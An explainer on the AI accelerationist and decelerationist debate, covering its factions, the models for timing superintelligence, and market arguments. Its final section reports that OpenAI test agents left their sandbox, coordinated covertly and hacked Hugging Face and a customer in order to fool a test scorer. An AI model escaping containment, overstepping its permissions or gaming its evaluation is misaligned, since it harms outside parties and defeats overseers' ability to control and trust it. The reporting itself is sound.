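# Faster or slower AI: the accelerationist and decelerationist debate and what it means for international rules, democracy and collective action

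## The two camps, their labels and the positions in between

Accelerationists and decelerationists disagree about how fast companies and states should develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Accelerationists want AI to arrive faster, or at least want no rules that slow it down, while decelerationists want developers to slow down, pause or stop. The debate took shape among researchers, investors and social media users in 2023, soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. By autumn 2026 it had reached the White House, and Dario Amodei, the head of the large AI company Anthropic, was asking his own industry to slow down.

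### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model in March 2023, but newer models surpassed it long ago, so it is no longer frontier AI.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Engineers train a modern model on data and then test its behaviour, rather than writing that behaviour line by line. Safety researchers told The Public's Radio that this way of building AI has made alignment harder.

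Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) points out that some writers set the bar at the brightest human minds in every field and others at the combined intelligence of humanity. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era. An American federal document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the older concept of superintelligence is much use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they object that hopeful and gloomy forecasters alike treat AI as a kind of separate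 species.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Amadori and colleagues describe a modern version, in which the number and talent of human experts no longer limit progress once AI does most of the research. Each improvement then speeds up the next, and a developer with a small lead pulls further ahead.

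How far this has gone is disputed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that it is starting to happen across the industry. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the estimate and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, which makes the estimate hard for outsiders to check. Narayanan warns that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating research, and that automating research need not speed up progress, let alone set off an explosion. He cites software, where many teams now let AI write almost all their code but ship only moderately faster. If METR is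 right, the pace at Anthropic has doubled, which is more than the software example suggests but still far from an explosion.

### Where the word "accelerationism" comes from

Accelerationism is older than the AI debate, both as a word and as an idea. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari described capitalism as a force that keeps breaking up old customs and boundaries. They wondered whether revolutionaries, instead of withdrawing from the world market, should go deeper into it and "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche.

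In the 1990s Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a circle of staff and students at the University of Warwick, took up the passage and turned it against Marx. They argued that capitalism would keep revolutionising itself until it produced an AI that surpassed and then eliminated humanity. They mixed this idea with cyberpunk novels and jungle music. The group had dissolved by the 2000s, and the name "accelerationism" caught on only in 2010, when the critic Benjamin Noys used it in his book *The Persistence of the Negative*. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams later proposed a left-wing version, which would use capitalism's own technology, automation above all, to get beyond capitalism.

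Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a separate movement, and the one that matters for AI policy. Its earliest known trace is a newsletter that four pseudonymous authors published in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could cause human extinction. Verdon and his allies argue from physics that the universe tends towards disorder and that life speeds this up by consuming energy. They conclude that civilisation should grow and use ever more energy, with AI as the means. Unlike Land, they expect this to turn out well for conscious beings, human or machine. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) describes the position in practice as moving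 faster and with no limits, and names the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, as its exponent.

Far-right extremists also call themselves accelerationists. They use the word to mean racial violence that hastens the collapse of society and clears the way for a white ethnostate. They share the label with e/acc but have no part in the argument about AI.

### "Doomer" and "decel"

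Most accelerationists are proud of their label. Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, both added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. The other side's labels come from its opponents. The common one is "doomer". E/acc supporters also coined "decel", short for decelerationist, which groups people worried about AI with people who want the economy to shrink. Most people given these labels reject them. Amodei says his support for regulation has drawn accusations including "doomerism", hype and regulatory capture (bending rules to suit one's own firm).

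The labels can overlap, because someone can want faster progress in energy, medicine and housing and still want human-level AI to wait. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in November 2023, had called himself a doomer in a post that August. Dazed (2023) quotes the post, in which he added that he was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI.

### The positions on one scale

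The table groups people by what they want done about the speed of AI development, regardless of what they believe about its dangers. It starts with those who want the fastest development and ends with those who want the slowest.

| Position | Held by | The view in one line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limits | Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc movement | Unrestricted technological progress is a good to maximise |
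| Speed with self-policing | The Trump White House; Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia | Build fast and let the companies police themselves |
| Ordinary technology | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | AI belongs with electricity and the internet, however large its effects |
| Pacing | Amodei | Slow the growth in capabilities so that safety work keeps up, without halting training |
| Conditional halt | Signers of the October 2025 superintelligence statement, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
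| Ban by treaty | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | States must jointly forbid superintelligence, because it would kill everyone |

The White House shares e/acc's dislike of regulation but asks for safety checks. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord there that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The vice president said the same day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Amodei also signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start", so a company's signature is weak evidence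 of where its head stands on the scale.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has shifted his position between the two camps. In August 2026 he said that AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but a few weeks later he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also told CBS that the US should go "as fast as we can", though without releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). When the interviewer Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang replied that the number was "not grounded on science". He has a point, and Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*), but the same shortage of evidence counts against Huang's own estimate of zero.

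Narayanan and Kapoor are in the middle of the table only because they ask for neither a race nor a halt. They disagree with both ends about what AI is. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) insist that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and they explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote from July, Narayanan (2026) holds that the framework is right unless and until something like recursive self-improvement breaks the continuity. In his comments on Anthropic's figures, he argues that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement, is a better target for regulation than compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI.

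Pacing differs from a pause, which is a temporary halt to development beyond a stated level. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause made little sense when it was first proposed in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to teach safety researchers much. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that other company heads backed Amodei's call for a slower pace within two days. A plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July goes a little further. The plan is for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the US and China, which would spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

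The two slowest positions both prohibit superintelligence, but they differ over how the prohibition should end. The October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute would end it once there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasise enforcement between states. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that the danger might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) used that line to mark one extreme of the debate.

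### Other ways of sorting the same people

eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, has three groups: doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. The middle consists of big companies, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, that talk about safety while keeping regulation to a minimum, with OpenAI on a "more complicated line" nearby. Amodei comes first among the doomers, in the same group as Yudkowsky. That is a rough fit, since Amodei wants to go on building the technology that Yudkowsky wants states to forbid.

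Amadori and colleagues sort people by the outcome they expect. Holders of the dominance doctrine think whoever builds superintelligence first will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Holders of the extinction doctrine think humanity will lose control of it. The replacement doctrine covers everyone, from enthusiasts to pessimists, who expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the world order. This classification groups Amodei with different people, because the paper repeatedly quotes his earlier essays as evidence for the dominance doctrine. In them, he wrote that democracies must have better models than China and might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

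Both placements have some merit. Believers in dominance and in extinction largely agree on how soon superintelligence will come and how powerful it will be, but disagree about whether its makers can control it. Ministers therefore have a reason to race if they think control is possible and a reason to stop if they don't. The replacement doctrine doesn't imply a particular speed, so Narayanan and Kapoor would fit there beside people who want to go much faster than they do. One reason for caution about the paper is that Andrea Miotti, one of its four authors, founded ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. The paper does acknowledge that many experts hedge across the three doctrines.

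### Those who reject the scale

Some critics consider the argument about speed itself a mistake. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), prioritizes present harms such as surveillance, the exploitation of workers and racial bias. She and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that they see behind both doomers and accelerationists. In a Prospect essay that the Berkman Klein Center (2024) presents as an account of a power struggle between the two camps, Ethan Zuckerman writes that both sincerely believe their proposals could affect countless future humans. Gebru objects that people alive now count for too little in a calculation of that size.

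*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text from DAIR with Andreessen's manifesto and a problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. DAIR's researchers reserve the right to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it, and they want the communities it would affect to help decide. Someone with these views might campaign hard for a rule against a facial-recognition product and have no opinion on a superintelligence treaty. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three groups treat AI's course as fixed. One text per group is weak evidence for that, and the argument fits critical scholars such as DAIR's worst, because the paper describes them as fatalists about governance but also credits them with informing the European Union's AI Act.

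Others who count three sides define the third one differently. The forum post *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* groups Gebru with Kate Crawford, Gary Marcus and Michael Lind as "pragmatists" who worry most about AI and power. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* separates people who fear far-future risks from people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfake generators are already doing.

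### Timeline, March 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: an open letter calls for a six-month moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4.
- May 2023: AI company heads and researchers sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- October 2023: Andreessen publishes *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
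- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier AI.
- January 2025: Trump revokes his predecessor's executive order on AI safety.
- April 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor publish *AI as Normal Technology*.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute releases the superintelligence statement.
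- 9 July 2026: Axios reports the plan for a verified US-China slowdown.
- 26 August 2026: METR publishes its investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House accord.
- 2 October 2026: The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) appears.
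- 5 November 2026: METR publishes its estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.
- 3 December 2026: the White House announces a deadline of 31 December for the accord's signers to hire outside auditors, Reuters reports.

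## The arguments for building AI faster

People who want advanced AI sooner rely mainly on four arguments. They say that delay leads to avoidable deaths, that life and markets tend to use ever more energy and people should help them do so, that customers already punish companies for unsafe products, and that an industry that stopped might never start again. The arguments are independent, and many accelerationists hold only one or two.

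### Delay costs lives

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die every year. If superintelligence could cure everything that kills them, including ageing, each year of delay would allow up to 60 million preventable deaths. Accelerationists conclude that nobody should delay superintelligence without a reason that outweighs those deaths.

The obvious reason to delay AI is safety. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.73% of the world's 8.2 billion, while extinction would kill everyone. So if AI would prevent all those deaths, and only people now alive count, a year's delay must lower the chance of extinction by 0.73 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save 82 million people on average, more than the 60 million who would die during the delay. Cutting it only to 9.5% would save 41 million, so the delay would lose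 more lives than it saved.

Both assumptions matter a great deal:

| Deaths AI would prevent | People who count | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | The 8.2 billion now alive | 0.73 points |
| Half | The 8.2 billion now alive | 0.37 points |
| One in ten | The 8.2 billion now alive | 0.07 points |
| All | Also 100 billion future people | 0.06 points |
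| All | Also 10 trillion future people | 0.0006 points |

The calculation also treats every death as an equal loss. If AI gave each person only ten extra years, a year's delay would deprive 60 million people of ten years each, while extinction would take about 50 years from everyone. The break-even point would then drop to roughly 0.15 percentage points.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted the interests of everyone who could live if humanity settled other galaxies. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth delaying settlement by more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay that long would lose only a very small share of the future lives that extinction would prevent.

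In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if the risk of universal death is below 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a dangerous operation. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

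The 97% figure applies to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, which few people are debating. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky objects that these were never the only options. He was an accelerationist for several years, and he and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They want developers to take the time to do it properly because they think a rushed superintelligence would kill everyone and deliver none of the benefits.

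Bostrom's main models do allow for waiting. In the basic version, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and people go on dying in the meantime. These are some of the best delays he finds:

| Share of the risk removed per year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
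| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The rule behind these numbers is roughly that waiting is worthwhile as long as *s* × *p* is larger than *m* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the remaining risk, *s* is the share of that risk that a year of research removes, and *m* is the yearly death rate. Bostrom sets *m* at 1 in 40, or 2.5%, because the average person has 40 years left. If the risk is 20% and a year of research removes a tenth of it, both sides equal 2%, so there is hardly any reason to wait.

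That death rate is more than three times the real one. Most people now alive are fairly young, and only about 0.73% of the population dies in a given year. If the same rule uses the real rate, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 7%, which takes roughly ten years instead of eight months. Bostrom's basic model therefore greatly overstates the harm of short delays.

Even as it stands, the paper supports haste less than its 97% figure suggests. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. That rises to 11.3 years if people discount the future at 3% a year, and drops to 6.7 if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. It goes back up to 8.4 if each extra year of life is also worth a little less than the one before. Launching immediately is best mainly when the risk is already low or when waiting barely reduces it.

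Bostrom summarizes the best strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that safety researchers learn most once they have the real system to study, so developers should build it quickly and then delay deployment for some months or a few years. This strategy depends on the system doing no harm during testing, and on developers being able to wait when the rewards of deployment are so close. Bostrom admits that there may be no single moment of launch, but he expects the reasoning to apply even then.

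Critics mostly attack the decision to count only the living. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent under present circumstances. In the forum discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that people would quote it as a general case for speed, although it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the stance all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. He also noted that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia. That describes politics accurately, but parents and governments do care about the next generation or two, and the 100 billion people in the fourth row of the table above would all be born within several centuries.

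Letting self-interest set the launch date creates a further problem. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies much the same rule to the survival of humanity. If other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and safety work removes a tenth of AI risk each year, humanity should wait until the risk of launching is about 1%. Someone who cares mostly about their own survival faces a much higher yearly chance of dying, so they will accept a much higher risk for everybody else. This gives an ageing head of an AI company a reason to launch earlier than is good for humanity.

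In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk is worth taking for wealth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs, though he calls his risk figures "completely made up". A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, or six times average annual consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and care less about another dollar. Jones shows that society should run the AI until the multiple equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this model.

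How long society should run the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the best run is 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, under which extra consumption loses its value faster, the best run is 4.5 years, which would raise consumption by 57% with a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on in either case. The yearly risk is an invented number and the answer is very sensitive to it, so the model is much better at identifying what matters than at giving advice.

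The accelerationist case for taking large risks is weak if AI promises only prosperity, but better if it also promises medical cures. Jones's second model treats extinction as a single gamble at the start. With risk aversion of 2, society should accept at most a 4.9% risk in exchange for 10% growth, and even infinite consumption raises that limit only to 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. This is because longer life and extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units", while extra consumption has diminishing returns.

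Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds it. The paper's original results on pauses contained a coding error. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal for some parameter values.

The argument that delaying AI lets people die whom it could have saved is strong against delays that don't make AI safer. It is also strong against a permanent ban, if only people alive today count. Its strength against a delay of a few years depends on how much a year of safety research reduces the risk from AI, which nobody has measured.

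### The argument from physics

Effective accelerationists have a more ambitious argument. They draw on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself into forms that absorb and disperse more of it. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Matter tends to organise itself into structures that disperse more energy.
2. Living things are such structures, and so are markets and civilisations.
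3. Advanced AI would let civilisation capture and use far more energy.
4. Therefore people should build it as fast as possible.

The argument's premises describe how the world works, but its conclusion is about what people should do. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. The argument needs an extra premise, that whatever the universe tends towards is good, and that premise is hard to believe. Ageing and death are natural tendencies, and accelerationists hope that AI will abolish them. A forest fire disperses energy much faster than a forest does, but nobody thinks that is a reason to start one.

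The physics is also a poor guide to how fast anyone should go. If the tendency to disperse energy is a law, people don't have to help it along, and if they can resist it, they still need a reason not to. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and turns nearly all of it into heat, with or without a civilisation. Humanity uses only about 20 terawatts, so anyone who valued dispersing energy for its own sake would have little reason to care about humanity.

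A defender can give up the moral claim and argue from competition instead. On this argument, societies that use more energy outgrow those that use less, so a society that wants to survive should keep growing. History offers some support for this, but competition favours whatever spreads best, which need not be human. Land and Verdon disagree on this point, and the energy argument can't show which of them is right.

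Another argument is that growth makes people's lives better, which is the central claim of Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) list the movement's main claims: everything good comes from growth, free markets are the best way to organise a technological society, human wants are infinite, and intelligence and energy use should drive each other upwards without end. They worry most about the faith in markets, because the incentives they see behind AI development, namely competition, profit and speed, don't align with safety. They propose that wealthy countries stop pursuing growth, on the ground that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met. Economists dispute that, but readers who reject it can still accept the point about incentives. They can believe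 that growth has been very good for humanity and still think that a particular product needs more testing.

Andreessen also makes the argument from deaths, and more bluntly. He writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that a prevented AI could have averted "a form of murder". But he counts only the deaths caused by delay. If withholding a life-saving AI is murder, so is releasing one that kills people, and we have to weigh the two against each other, as Bostrom and Jones try to do. His best support comes from medicine, where regulators have a reason to be too slow because they get the blame for drugs that harm patients and hardly any for good drugs that arrive late. Yet much of the medical benefit may not need the newest models. Bostrom thinks that a breakthrough against ageing could come from specialised AI or ordinary research, and that if people could see one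 coming, the best date for superintelligence might be decades later.

### Competition and safe products

In September 2026 two heads of large companies argued that the market would keep AI safe. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote on 16 September that trust and alignment were fast becoming the most important qualities that set AI models apart. He argued that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions, so any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind, and each lab therefore has the motive and the means to go no faster than safety allows. Jensen Huang had said the day before that innovation and safety go together and that AI safety needs no new laws. He again left it to the companies to stop if they felt they were losing control. Both statements appear in the Chinese report *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (roughly, "a furious row over whether AI should brake") (母, 2026).

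Zuckerberg is right about a large class of failures, those where the customer suffers the harm, can see it, and can switch to a rival. For example, a company that buys a coding agent will notice fairly soon if the agent deletes files or lies about its work, and will stop using it.

The most serious risks lack those features. When OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks in 2026, the harm fell on outsiders, who couldn't punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription. Some customers want an agent that will break into other people's computers, and an agent that obeys them is aligned with its user but dangerous to everyone else. AI that helps build its successor does so inside the lab, before any customer has seen it. Companies in a market also learn from failures after they happen, which is too late if a failure is irreversible. Carmakers had a commercial reason to protect their passengers too,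 yet the United States still found it necessary to require seat belts in new cars from 1968.

Safety also costs money. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that companies can reduce the risk by monitoring their models more closely during training or by delaying when something looks dangerous, but only if they have a lead over their rivals and some market power. If Decker is right, fiercer competition makes AI less safe, contrary to Zuckerberg's prediction. Decker is not a decelerationist. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, and he opposes a halt by the leading companies, arguing that the laggards would catch up and take bigger risks. His post carried an advertisement from Mechanize, an AI company, though he says his views are independent of it.

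Zuckerberg has a partial reply, because he also wants more, and more varied, independent evaluators. Outside tests would show customers differences they can't discover themselves. The tests would do less for people who never chose the product, unless someone had the power to stop a release. He also wants labs to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. That is good advice, but it isn't clear that market pressure would make labs follow it.

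The heads of several leading labs asked for a slower pace, which may seem odd if the market already rewards caution. Accelerationists tend to explain this by self-interest. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against overpriced markets, argued on 14 September that a slowdown protects established companies from rivals who are catching up, that talk of dangerous power is good advertising before a stock market listing, and that it provides an excuse for growth that was already slowing. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the labs may be sincere, but thinks pacing would also give them useful time to reduce the "overhangs" that rapidly advancing models create.

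These suspicions are reasonable. Anthropic had reportedly signed deals for $517 billion worth of computing power in the previous eleven months, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to stop, though it fits a wish to go somewhat slower. But Huang sells the chips that a faster race would use, so both sides' motives are about equally suspect, and examining them doesn't settle the question of safety.

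### Whether a halt could be undone

Some accelerationists accept that AI is dangerous but still oppose a pause, because they think it would become permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this case from economics. It argues that AI progress is driven by the steady improvement of computer chips, known as Moore's law, and by rapid growth in investment, which depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. A pause would break the momentum, and investors would leave and be slow to return. The result would probably be another "AI winter", like those of the 1970s and late 1980s, when funding for AI collapsed. Since wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, the essay concludes that the best time to go ahead is now.

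Bostrom has a similar worry. His list of fourteen ways in which a pause could backfire includes a short moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". It also includes the opposite danger, that chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime and AI leaps forward when the pause ends. A single pause can't easily do both, because restarting gets cheaper every year if hardware keeps improving.

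For a rough estimate, suppose a pause scared investors into cutting spending on computing power by nine-tenths. If the computing power that a dollar buys kept doubling every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, developers could afford today's training runs again after about seven years. At 60 million deaths a year, that delay would lose up to 420 million lives, or 5% of the people now alive. On the narrow view that counts only the living, this enormous loss would be justified only if the pause cut the risk of extinction by about five percentage points. But wolajacy's argument holds only if the pause stops AI almost permanently, and both earlier AI winters ended.

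Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear that AI development would never restart after a ban slightly crazy. She compares it to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is as good as its supporters say. Her argument is persuasive about the very long run, but it is less comforting to someone who is 70, for whom a ten-year delay may well mean missing the benefits altogether. It also depends on a future government being free to lift the ban.

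A pause also needn't reverse the industry's growth. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a single company stops training more capable models and moves its staff to alignment and product work. It would resume training if the pause didn't lead others to stop. The company would keep selling its existing models, so investors could still expect revenue. This answers the fear that investment would collapse better than it answers the fear that rivals, including China, would use the time to take the lead.

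There is a little evidence on how investors react. On 30 November 2026, the day wolajacy's essay appeared, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training its next model, and a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve its successor. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). One company's share price on one morning is weak evidence about a worldwide halt lasting years, but it suggests that investors can distinguish a short delay from the end of the business.

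Venkatesh Rao goes further in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), arguing that an accelerationist ought to want pacing. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying that careful movement gets soldiers there sooner. wolajacy's own premises give a reason to agree. If progress depends on the mood of investors, a serious accident could end the boom as surely as a pause could. Self-driving cars are a small example. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year.

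The comparison works only if a slower pace would prevent such accidents and wouldn't become the long halt that wolajacy fears. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, agrees that stopping AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, but he thinks pacing is different because the speed can go up as well as down. He adds that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, so an accelerationist persuaded by Rao still has no specific mechanism to support.

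## The arguments for slowing AI down

The case for slowing AI down depends on whether extra time would make it safer. Decelerationists think it would, and many are as hopeful about AI's benefits as accelerationists are. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, yet he still wants his industry to go slower.

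### The argument step by step

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to understand and control AI systems.
2. Recursive self-improvement will widen this gap.
3. Some failures of a very capable AI system would be irreversible.
4. Slowing the growth in capabilities, and using the time for safety work, therefore makes such a failure less likely.

Capabilities grow quickly partly because they are easy to measure. A developer can score a model on coding problems and keep training it until the score goes up. Alignment is harder to score, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. A Google DeepMind employee known as Xerxes writes in a comment in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

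The second step needs more support than it usually gets. AI can speed up safety research too, and one commenter in the same post is "shocked" by how much AI agents have helped the best alignment researchers he knows. The gap widens only if capabilities research benefits more, which seems likely because AI does best on tasks with a clear score. People also check work at human speed, so if AI does a month of research in a day, a company must either wait for its staff to review it or trust the AI's own account of what it did. The AI researcher David Krueger said it would be "insane" to hand full control to a system that isn't clearly aligned (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

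If an AI system escapes human control for good, engineers can't learn from the accident as they do after a plane crash. Even a small risk of this can matter, but it has to be large enough to justify postponing AI's benefits.

How large depends on the fourth step. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. At the break-even rate of 0.73 percentage points a year, a two-year delay must lower the chance of extinction by about 1.5 points. Safety researchers would have to remove about 7% of the risk if it is 20%, but nearly three-quarters if it is 2%. Two people could therefore agree about the value of safety research and still disagree about a delay because one thinks AI is less dangerous to begin with.

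### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Decelerationists most often cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, in which AI agents that the company was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that the agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal Labs, a New York cloud provider.

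OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both gave detailed accounts on 26 August. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote the METR report. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

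The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. To pass a task, an agent had to break into software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. But agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system, and then to get online. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

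METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the test's answers, as early reports said. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

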